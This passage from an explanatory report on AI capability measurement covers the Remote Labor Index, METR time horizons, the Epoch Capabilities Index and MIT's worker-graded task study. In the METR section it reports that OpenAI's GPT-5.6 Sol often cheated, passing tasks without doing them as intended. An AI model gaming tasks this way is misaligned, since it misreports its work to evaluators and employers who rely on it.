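The update did not test an older model in the new setup, so nobody can separate the setup's effect exactly from that of better models, but a rough upper limit is possible. Opus 4.6 completed 10 projects in the old setup and Opus 4.8 completed 20 in the new one. If Opus 4.8 is at least as capable as Opus 4.6, the new setup added at most about ten projects for a model of that level. Fable 5 then completed 18 more than Opus 4.8 with the same software and time limit. It had three times the budget, but the Center for AI Safety set both budgets high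 enough for most projects to finish. So most of the rise from 10 projects to 38 probably came from better models, including their ability to use the new tools.

The increase after that is steeper and harder to explain. Fable 5.1 completed only five more projects than Fable 5, but Fable 5.2 completed 56 more than Fable 5.1. The time limit was still 24 hours, according to Welingelichte Kringen, but the article doesn't give Fable 5.2's budget. A larger budget or a better scaffold could have caused part of the jump. Without Fable 5.2, the best score in November would have been 21.3%, so the recent trend depends heavily on one model.

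The Center for AI Safety said in November that the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, which is about four doublings and matches that rate. But the 2.5% came from a weaker setup and is too low, so the growth looks faster than the models' own progress. Welingelichte Kringen also points out that the pace can't last, because a percentage can't exceed 100. After one more doubling, to 83%, the score couldn't double again. The forecast about all remote work also goes beyond what the test measures, since the test leaves out client contact and teamwork.

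Even so, the rise has made earlier descriptions of the index out of date. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, an entry in its catalogue of benchmarks, still puts scores in the low single digits and labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Outsiders can examine only ten of the projects, because the team keeps the other 230 private so that developers can't train models on them. This makes the rise harder to dismiss as memorized answers, but it also prevents other researchers from checking most of the judgments.

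### An AI judge that was too generous

Human judging is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to do it. The agent opened both sets of files in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its pass mark so that it accepted about 3% of the work from four earlier models, as human evaluators had. They then tested it on two models they had not used to set the pass mark.

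| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, the judge's score corresponds to 43 completed projects instead of 15. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect). It was therefore useful for comparing models, but not for measuring how much work AI could do.

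The Center for AI Safety blames the judge's weak computer skills. To discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and examine the shapes, which agents do badly. The pass mark may have made the problem worse, because the researchers set it using models whose failures were often obvious, and newer models' failures look more like successes.

The same weakness could affect the critic agent, which also has to open files and find faults. This calls for caution with other tests that use AI judges, although a judge that only has to read text faces an easier task. The human evaluators may miss faults too. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes per project at launch, when many failures were immediately obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as AI work improved, and suggested using more experienced people and giving them more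 time. Evaluator disagreement matters more for a model that completes 99 projects than for one that completes six.

### Long projects are not harder

In mid-2026, agents had for the first time completed enough projects for the Center for AI Safety to check whether they did worse on longer ones. It grouped the projects by how long the freelancer had taken and found that the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

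METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety accepts that this holds in some fields, such as programming, but found that it described the RLI's results poorly. An agent may be unable to transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving game, even when a skilled person can do it quickly. It may also take only minutes to produce a program or digital picture that would take a person hours.

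The evidence that success rates stay flat as projects get longer is thin. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects, so splitting the projects into four groups by length would leave about five successes in each, and two more or fewer could change the direction of the trend. When GDPval launched, models' win rates on it fell as tasks got longer. The difference may come from the mix of work. GDPval consists largely of office documents, where a longer task is often a bigger version of a shorter one. In the RLI, a short project and a long one may have nothing in common, so differences in the kind of work can hide any effect of length. Within a single field, such as architecture, longer projects might still be harder.

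For freelance work as a whole, though, a project's length appears to be a poor guide to how soon AI will take it over. Agents could learn to do a 40-hour web project before they can do a two-hour transcription.

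## Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index report percentages, so neither can compare models that all score close to 0 or close to 100. Tracking AI over many years requires a scale that covers both models that fail at one-line programming questions and models that finish day-long projects. METR's time horizon is one such scale, based on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI built another, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by linking the results of dozens of existing tests.

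### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. One that takes a person nine minutes is fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one that takes eight hours is making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. A computer program scores every task.

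METR paid skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model then tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success, p, for a task that takes people time t:

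p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI spends on it. An AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of completing every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

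### What one model's curve implies

METR first published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β). Taking natural logarithms gives β = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.585. With this slope, the odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles.

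| Success rate | Task length on Opus 4.5's curve | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours | Calculated from the curve |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | Published by METR |
| 80% | 27 minutes | Published by METR |
| 95% | About 2 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

The two-minute figure for 95% comes from the curve, not from direct measurement, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.5 failed one in 20 two-minute office tasks. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the 52-hour figure is an extrapolation.

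METR can't measure a 99% horizon, according to a note on the method's limits by one of the paper's main authors (METR, 2026). It would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% horizon as more useful than the 50% horizon for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. But an agent still fails one in five tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept without review. METR says that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

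### The series and its doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from that update. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 dates from March, after METR corrected its method.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 hour 46 minutes |
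| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes–3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes–12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | – |

The intervals are wide because a different sample of tasks could give a very different horizon. With the original suite, Opus 4.5's interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR advises against drawing conclusions from a model's 10% or 20% lead over the previous best.

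METR trusts the trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The next table gives the doubling times from the January update, and its last column converts the results from the enlarged task suite into growth per year.

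| Models released | Original suite | Enlarged suite | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR had no results on the enlarged suite for models from before 2023, so the first row uses their original horizons in both columns.

The two task suites show different rates of progress for largely the same models. Switching to the new tasks lowered the measured time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks therefore affects both the measured length of time horizons and how fast they grow, although progress since 2023 is fast on both suites.

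*METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the update, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their estimate for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only seven models.

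In March, METR (2026) reported that its curve-fitting method had mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less, so the doubling time since 2024 was probably a little longer than 89 days. The penalty also tended to make 80% horizons too short. The slope of 0.585 for Opus 4.5 comes from the old method, and a corrected curve would probably give a 95% horizon somewhat longer than two minutes.

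### Too few long tasks

Models improved faster than METR could add tasks too hard for them. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR said at the time that the newest models could already do most of the suite. When a model's estimated time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve.

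In METR's March analysis, changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better. The real results included a few failures on very easy tasks, which flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

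A handful of tasks can matter almost as much. Excluding the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 did particularly well on a few public machine learning problems, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result. Leaked solutions could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them.

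The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimates that 80% of its guessed lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are more likely to have been overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

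METR reported the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". When it added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it often cheated, passing tasks without doing them as intended. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways. The usual rule counts cheating as failure and gives 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

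The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives Sol a shorter horizon than Opus 4.6, although Sol came later and was probably not weaker. The rule can understate an AI's ability, because an AI that cheats on a task may also be able to do it properly. An employer would still have to reject the work, however, so 11.3 hours may be a reasonable estimate of the length of task Sol could be trusted to do, though a poor estimate of its ability.

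Longer tasks are expensive to create because someone has to build a project that needs no outside information, write a program that scores it fairly and pay professionals to spend days on it. Fewer than half of the people who tried METR's longer tasks succeeded, so getting each usable completion time requires several attempts. Work that takes a person weeks also usually involves colleagues, and the suite has no task in which the AI deals with other people. A suite of longer tasks would either leave out these interactions or be much harder to score.

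METR has not published a replacement for its time-horizon measurements. In mid-November 2026, the list of work on its website still linked to the same measurements, and the newer items included an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The time-horizon series has no reliable value after the spring, although other tests recorded large gains that year.

### Which people set the clock

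A time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, but no horizon length, including an eight-hour working day, marks the point at which AI becomes better than humans. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to the people they had hired, those people had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which o3 had already passed in 2025.

Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5 hours artificially low. They paid a bonus for success and speed, which encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task. Some also lacked the right expertise or may have got bored.

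*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model and people are equally likely to succeed. Claude had roughly matched METR's hired professionals, so the curves of success rate against task length hardly cross, which gives an absurd horizon of 444 billion minutes. The result depends heavily on how well people are assumed to perform. If properly motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level moves much less, from early to late 2026, because the models are improving so quickly.

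The people METR hired were also new to each task. To see how much that mattered, Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from METR's own software to the staff who maintained it and to outside professionals. The outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and an outsider more than an hour and a half, and the models failed it in all 30 attempts. Model success rates fitted the outsiders' times better than the maintainers' times.

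This comparison covers only four problems, so the exact ratio means little. But if it held more widely, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to between 16 and 58 minutes of an experienced employee's time. METR therefore compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer. The people who now do most knowledge work know their employer's files, customers and habits, so they are much harder to outperform than the outsiders whose times METR used.

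### From software to other knowledge work

Software is a favorable field for AI because tests give clear results and a model can check its own work as it goes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines whether similar trends hold in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though with less robust data. It found that horizons also grew exponentially in those fields, but from very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for work that requires seeing and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly.

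On an exponential trend, even a 100-fold gap is a delay rather than a permanent barrier. Horizons for screen work would need five to seven doublings to grow by a factor of 40 to 100 and reach the current software level. That would take three to four years if they doubled every seven months, or 16 to 19 months if they doubled every 89 days.

The growth rate matters much more than the starting level. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. On the trend they used, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would add only about seven months, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years. The argument that the trend transfers to other fields therefore depends on whether they improve as fast as software. METR's evidence that they do is suggestive, but it has much less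 evidence for other fields than for software.

In some kinds of work, human time may not be a useful measure of difficulty. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether a model could do it, and METR's note says its author still doesn't know why. Length did not predict success on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects either, and in a worker-graded study of text tasks, success fell more gently with length than METR's slopes would suggest. Where length and difficulty are unrelated, a model's time horizon can still be calculated, but it won't predict whether the model can do a given job.

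METR's tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work. They are scored automatically and involve no other people, the situation rarely changes on its own, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. They improved at a similar rate on both, which is some evidence that the trend carries over to messier work. But even the messy tasks had to be ones a program could score, so the comparison leaves out the messiest work. METR has since found that models do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

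The choice of tasks could also bias the trend. METR says in its note that its designers mostly build tasks that current models fail but might manage within a year or two. AI companies can train models on any task that a program can score. Models may therefore improve faster on this kind of task than on work that needs a person's judgment, even if the companies haven't seen METR's own tasks.

METR agrees with many of these objections. Its note says that a company cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's time horizon, and that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. A better model may need help half as often, but its failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. The note's author stands by the long-run trend in software and research tasks, and by a straight extrapolation that reaches a one-month horizon around 2030. Several forecasts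 of AI progress start from such an extrapolation, but it concerns software, and even a perfect forecast of it would not establish when AI will outperform humans at law or accounting.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tests than METR's suite, but it gives up the link to human time. Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks and about 200 models. Most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks, so averaging their scores would reward those that happened to take easier ones. Epoch AI instead estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time, with a formula much like METR's:

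score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. METR bases each task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it, while Epoch AI estimates difficulty entirely from how the models perform.

The index can compare models that have never taken the same test. For example, suppose α is 1 for two tests. On the easier one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 90%, which puts B about 2.2 units above A. On the harder one, B scores only 10% and model C scores 50%, which puts C about 2.2 units above B. C is therefore about 4.4 units above A.

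The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed the scale. On the current scale, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Between GPT-5 and Astra it rose by about 16 points a year, so there is no sign of a slowdown or of much further acceleration.

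ECI scores compare AI models only with each other, so nobody can say which score corresponds to a human professional. Having accountants and lawyers take all the tests would not fully solve this. A single number summarizes AI models fairly well because those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, but people have a different pattern of strengths. The same person might rank below GPT-4 on a test of graduate-level science and above Astra on one that requires following events in a video, which would give her two very different positions on the scale.

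Even a sensible average position for people on the index would describe performance on benchmarks, not in jobs, because the index can't measure abilities that none of its benchmarks test.

### Two axes without a natural unit

METR's chart of time horizons in minutes curves steeply upward, while the ECI rises in a nearly straight line. Both cover much the same models over the same years. Their shapes differ mostly because of the vertical axis, though readers could take the first as evidence of explosive progress and the second as evidence of steady progress. METR's chart also becomes roughly straight on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same space.

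How large an advance in AI appears depends on whether time horizons are compared in minutes or in doublings. The horizon rose from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was just over one doubling, out of more than 14 since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with a horizon of two seconds. Minutes are a poor unit of capability, because hardly anyone would say that an update to one company's model achieved more than the whole previous history of the field.

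The time people take to complete a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. METR's maintainers solved some problems 18 times as fast as skilled outsiders, but that doesn't make them 18 times as good at programming. If a small step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, then a model that improves by equal steps will have a time horizon that keeps doubling. The exponential curve would then partly reflect how human completion time rises with difficulty, and not only how fast AI is improving.

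The ECI is not measured in minutes, but its units depend on an assumption. Its S-shaped formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 73% to 88% on the same test. Another S-shaped formula might fit the scores about as well but give different distances between models. The ranking would hardly change, but any claim that progress has sped up depends on those distances.

METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both show faster progress from about 2024, but they may not independently confirm it, because the tests changed around the same time. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and reasoning appeared just as companies began training models to reason. By then the best models had also mastered METR's single-step questions, so their time horizons depended on its longer tasks. If newer and longer tasks separate models more sharply, both measures could rise faster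 even if AI's underlying progress did not speed up. The models did get better at those tasks, but how much faster they improved is less certain than either measure suggests.

The choice of axis matters less for predicting when AI will outperform people at most knowledge work. If a known value on a measure marked that point, rescaling the axis would move the curve and the value together, so AI would still reach it on the same day. Forecasting the day would require choosing a curve to extend. METR has some evidence for an exponential, which fitted its time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve did. But no known value on either time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index marks the point at which AI outperforms people at most knowledge work. Both measures are good evidence that AI has improved quickly and has not stalled, but neither can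 show how much further it has to go before it does an accountant's or a paralegal's work better than they do.

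## A worker-graded test of 3,000 text tasks

METR's time horizons come almost entirely from software tasks that a program can score. To test a broader range of work, Mertens, Kuzee and seven colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group asked people with experience in many occupations to grade AI's answers to tasks from their own line of work. Their preliminary results, released on April 1, 2026, as *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,205 evaluations. A July revision with 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations kept the main conclusion but changed several of the numbers.

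### From O*NET entry to graded answer

The researchers started with O*NET's 18,786 task statements. They kept the 11,768 for which GPT-4 estimated that a text-only AI model could cut a worker's time by more than 10%. This removed most physical work but kept the written parts of physical jobs. They then used GPT-5 to turn each statement into six scenarios of about 150 words each, and to check that every scenario covered a meaningful part of the original task, needed only a text answer and included all the necessary information.

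Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in at most 700 words. The graders came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each grader confirmed that a scenario was realistic, rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.5 hours. The researchers discarded about a third of the data because of failed attention checks, implausible times or contradictory answers.

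In one five-minute task, a restaurant's payment system has failed and a waiter has to write three separate bills for a table of five. A $12 plate of calamari, half price before 6 p.m., is split between two of the bills, so each should include $3 for it. One model charged $6 on both bills, and the grader marked its answer down for factual errors.

The scale runs from 1 to 9. Answers rated 1 to 3 are not useful, and those rated 4 to 6 are useful after editing. A 7 means that a manager would accept the answer without edits as "minimally sufficient". An 8 means average quality, and a 9 means superior quality. The main results count 7 or more as success. The table shows how much the results depend on this threshold, using the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all 41 models in April.

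| Time a person needs | Sufficient or better | Average or better | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 71% | 60% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 52% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 45% | 24% |

The success rate falls by more than half from the lowest grading standard to the highest, but by only 9 to 15 percentage points when tasks are almost 100 times as long.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues contrast two ways AI could take over work. In a "crashing wave", AI nearly always fails at tasks of a certain length, then quickly masters them. In a "rising tide", it does moderately well on tasks of all lengths and improves gradually on all of them.

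The slope of success against task length distinguishes the two. If p is the probability of success and T the time a person needs, the researchers fit the same kind of curve as METR:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log₁₀ T

The left side is the log-odds of success, and β is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long. If the slope is steep, only tasks within a narrow range of lengths have middling success rates. When a better model shifts the curve, those tasks go quickly from failure to success. If the slope is flat, the same shift raises success rates slightly for tasks of every length.

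The slope was −0.31 in April and −0.27 in July. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same formula to METR's original data, they got a slope of −1.08. The next table shows a model's calculated success rate on longer tasks, starting from one on which it succeeds 60% of the time.

| Task length | Slope of −0.27 | Slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times as long | 53% | 34% |
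| 100 times as long | 47% | 15% |

If time horizons grow tenfold a year, a task on METR's steeper slope takes about four years to go from a 10% success rate to 90%. At the July study's rate of progress, it would take almost 11 years. Employers and workers would have some warning in either case, but much more in the second.

The doubling time that METR uses to describe progress can be misleading when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, because a small rise in a nearly flat curve greatly increases the task length at which it crosses 50%. In the April version's estimates, success on a task of any given length rose by only 8 to 11 percentage points a year, yet the length of task that models complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 3.8 months. The July version put the doubling time at 2.7 months, slightly shorter than METR's 89 days. Raising the quality bar makes the horizon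 much shorter. In the second quarter of 2024, frontier models had a 50% horizon of about three hours for sufficient work, but only nine minutes for average work. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

### Why the slope is so flat

The field of work does not explain METR's steeper slope. On the study's computer and mathematical tasks, the slope was −0.29, hardly steeper than the average for all occupations. METR's very short tasks don't explain the difference either, since its slope was still −0.99 after the researchers removed them.

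Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's data also have a flat stretch, where tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. More than half of the worker-graded tasks take longer than two hours, so they fall outside the flat stretch.

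Mistakes about task length could account for more of the gap. METR timed people on many of its tasks, while the graders on Prolific only estimated how long tasks would take. If they often mistook two-hour tasks for ten-hour ones, length would appear to matter less than it does. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into the one they found, an error they consider implausibly large.

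But the simulation adds errors to the lengths that graders reported, which already contain errors, so it probably understates the problem. METR was less sure about noise in task lengths than about any other part of its March analysis. If the graders' typical estimate was wrong by a factor of two, and both lengths and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, errors would make up almost half of the variance in reported lengths. The true slope would then be about −0.5, nearly twice as steep as the published one but less than half as steep as METR's. If the typical error was a factor of 2.4, the true slope would be about −1, close to METR's. An error of that size is possible. In a forum comment on METR's data, Korenblit uses a figure that implies it, which is that about 60% of estimated lengths fall within a factor of three of the measured ones.

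Errors in the grades also flatten the curve. Only one person graded each answer, and professionals often disagree about the quality of office work. If one verdict in ten were wrong, a true success rate of 95% would be measured as 86%, and a true rate of 5% as 14%.

The way GPT-5 wrote the scenarios may also have made long tasks easier. For the O*NET task of helping students with their coursework outside class, the scenario asks for an outline of a 30-minute tutoring session, not the tutoring itself. Another scenario asks for a nine-month leadership program at a manufacturing firm, a task that takes a person about a week. A model has to fit its answer into 700 words. Mertens and colleagues point out that this limit could have hurt models on long tasks, which would make the slope steeper. It could also have helped them, because a grader who accepts a two-page outline hasn't tested whether the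 model can do a week of work.

*Rising Tides*, a blog post drafted with the help of AI models, raises the related objection that graders may have been tired or generous when they judged answers to long tasks, and that many probably guessed they were grading AI. The July revision includes a partial check on carelessness. The slope was almost the same for graders who passed every attention check (−0.267) as for those who failed one (−0.272). This doesn't rule out leniency, because an attentive grader can still be generous.

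The evidence for a gradual rise is therefore good for short written answers to fully described problems. It is weaker for long tasks, because an answer in this study may have little in common with what an employer would expect after a week of work.

### The projection to 2029

In April, Mertens and colleagues estimated that frontier models succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting three to four hours in the second quarter of 2024, and on about 65% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, models would produce minimally sufficient work 80–95% of the time on most text tasks by 2029.

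The calculation assumes that log-odds grow at a constant rate. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 65% has log-odds of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. That is a gain of about 0.124 a quarter. After another 17 quarters, at the end of 2029, the log-odds would be 0.62 + 17 × 0.124 = 2.72, which is a success rate of 94%. If growth halves after the third quarter of 2025, the log-odds would reach only 1.67, which is a success rate of 84% and about two and a half times as many failures.

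The rounded figures of 50% and 65% imply slightly faster growth than the trend the researchers fitted to all their data in April. Under that trend, a task with a 50% success rate reaches only 61% by the third quarter of 2025. The table shows the same calculation using the fitted trends from both versions. The July version starts from a 60% success rate on tasks that take about an hour and a half.

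| Basis | Success in mid-2024 | Growth in log-odds per year | End of 2029, steady growth | End of 2029, growth halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, rounded figures | 50% | 0.50 | 94% | 84% |
| April, fitted trend | 50% | 0.37 | 88% | 78% |
| July, fitted trend | 60% | 0.41 | 93% | 86% |

The last few percentage points of success take much longer to gain. On the July trend, the success rate for the 90-minute task reaches 95% in 2030 but 99% only in 2034. Mertens and colleagues similarly expect near-perfect success at average quality by about 2035, though they warn that this estimate is aggressive. They regard all their projections as an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling up and improvements in algorithms may be slowing.

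The projection may also be too slow, because its rate of progress was estimated from 2024 and 2025 and may be out of date. The newest models in the study date from August 2025. GDPval's top score rose by 1.8 in log-odds in the seven months after that test's launch, a gain that would take more than four years at the July trend. The comparison is loose, because GDPval's top score comes from the single best model, while the study's "frontier" group for the last quarter has nine models, including cheaper ones such as GPT-5 mini. The July trend predicts about 81% success on 90-minute tasks for models released at the end of 2026, so repeating the survey with those models would test that prediction.

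### Sufficient, superior and unaided work

An AI that produces minimally sufficient work 94% of the time may still be worse than the people who now do the job, since most of them presumably do better than the minimum most of the time. The rating closest to "better than humans" is 9, and the July version projects success rates of 78–91% at that level by 2030, compared with 88–97% for sufficient work. An ordinary worker's output can't be better than the ordinary standard most of the time, so AI could pass the typical worker on tasks like these well before it reached a 90% success rate at the highest level.

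The study can't show when AI would outperform human workers, because its graders compared AI with their idea of a worker. GDPval's graders compared AI's work with a professional's finished work without knowing which was which. If people from the same occupations had answered the study's scenarios, some of their answers would also have received a 6 or less, but nobody knows how many.

Success also varies by occupation. In the July data, models produced sufficient answers to 64% of office and administrative tasks, 56% each in management, business and finance, and computing, and 50% of legal tasks. Models therefore scored below their overall average of 60% on much of what is usually called knowledge work. That average also includes written tasks from maintenance and food preparation.

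The remaining failures could be expensive. If an AI writes 1,000 documents and 94% are acceptable, someone has to find the other 60, and checking every document for 20 minutes takes more than 330 hours. *Rising Tides* argues that a legal brief or engineering calculation can't be used unless someone verifies it independently, which would eliminate the time savings. That goes too far as a general rule, since checking a document often takes much less time than writing it. But some mistakes are hard to see. Fortune (2026) recalls a law firm that apologized after citations invented by AI appeared in a bankruptcy filing. A grader who didn't look up the cases might well have rated such a filing sufficient.

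The text-only format leaves out even more, since the models never had to open a file, use an employer's software, or ask a colleague for a missing number. The July trend puts the group of models that includes GPT-5 above 70% on 90-minute tasks, yet GPT-5 completed only four of the 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects differ from the text tasks in many ways, including length and the need for visual work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supplied context. It does show that a high score on written scenarios is weak evidence that a model can complete whole assignments.

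In April, Mertens and colleagues gave three reasons not to treat their success rates as the share of tasks that companies could automate. Giving a model the right information can be difficult or costly in a real workplace, some uses would not pay for themselves, and the sample favored occupations that are easy to survey, which may also be easier to automate. The third concern has seemed smaller since July, because the overall success rate stayed at 60% when the number of evaluations more than tripled.

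Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reported the April results as evidence that AI would change people's work without replacing them en masse. The study did not measure employment, and its authors say that a gradual rise can still be very disruptive if it is fast. MIT FutureTech had made the narrower claim that the work challenges the idea that AI abilities arrive in sudden surges. A gradual rise gives workers several years' notice, but the July version also warns that it makes retraining less protective. Someone who moves to text-based tasks that AI currently does badly will find it improving at those too.

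## Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own staff's work

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho suggested that people have AI attempt tasks they regularly do at work, judge whether they would use the results, and repeat the exercise as models improve.

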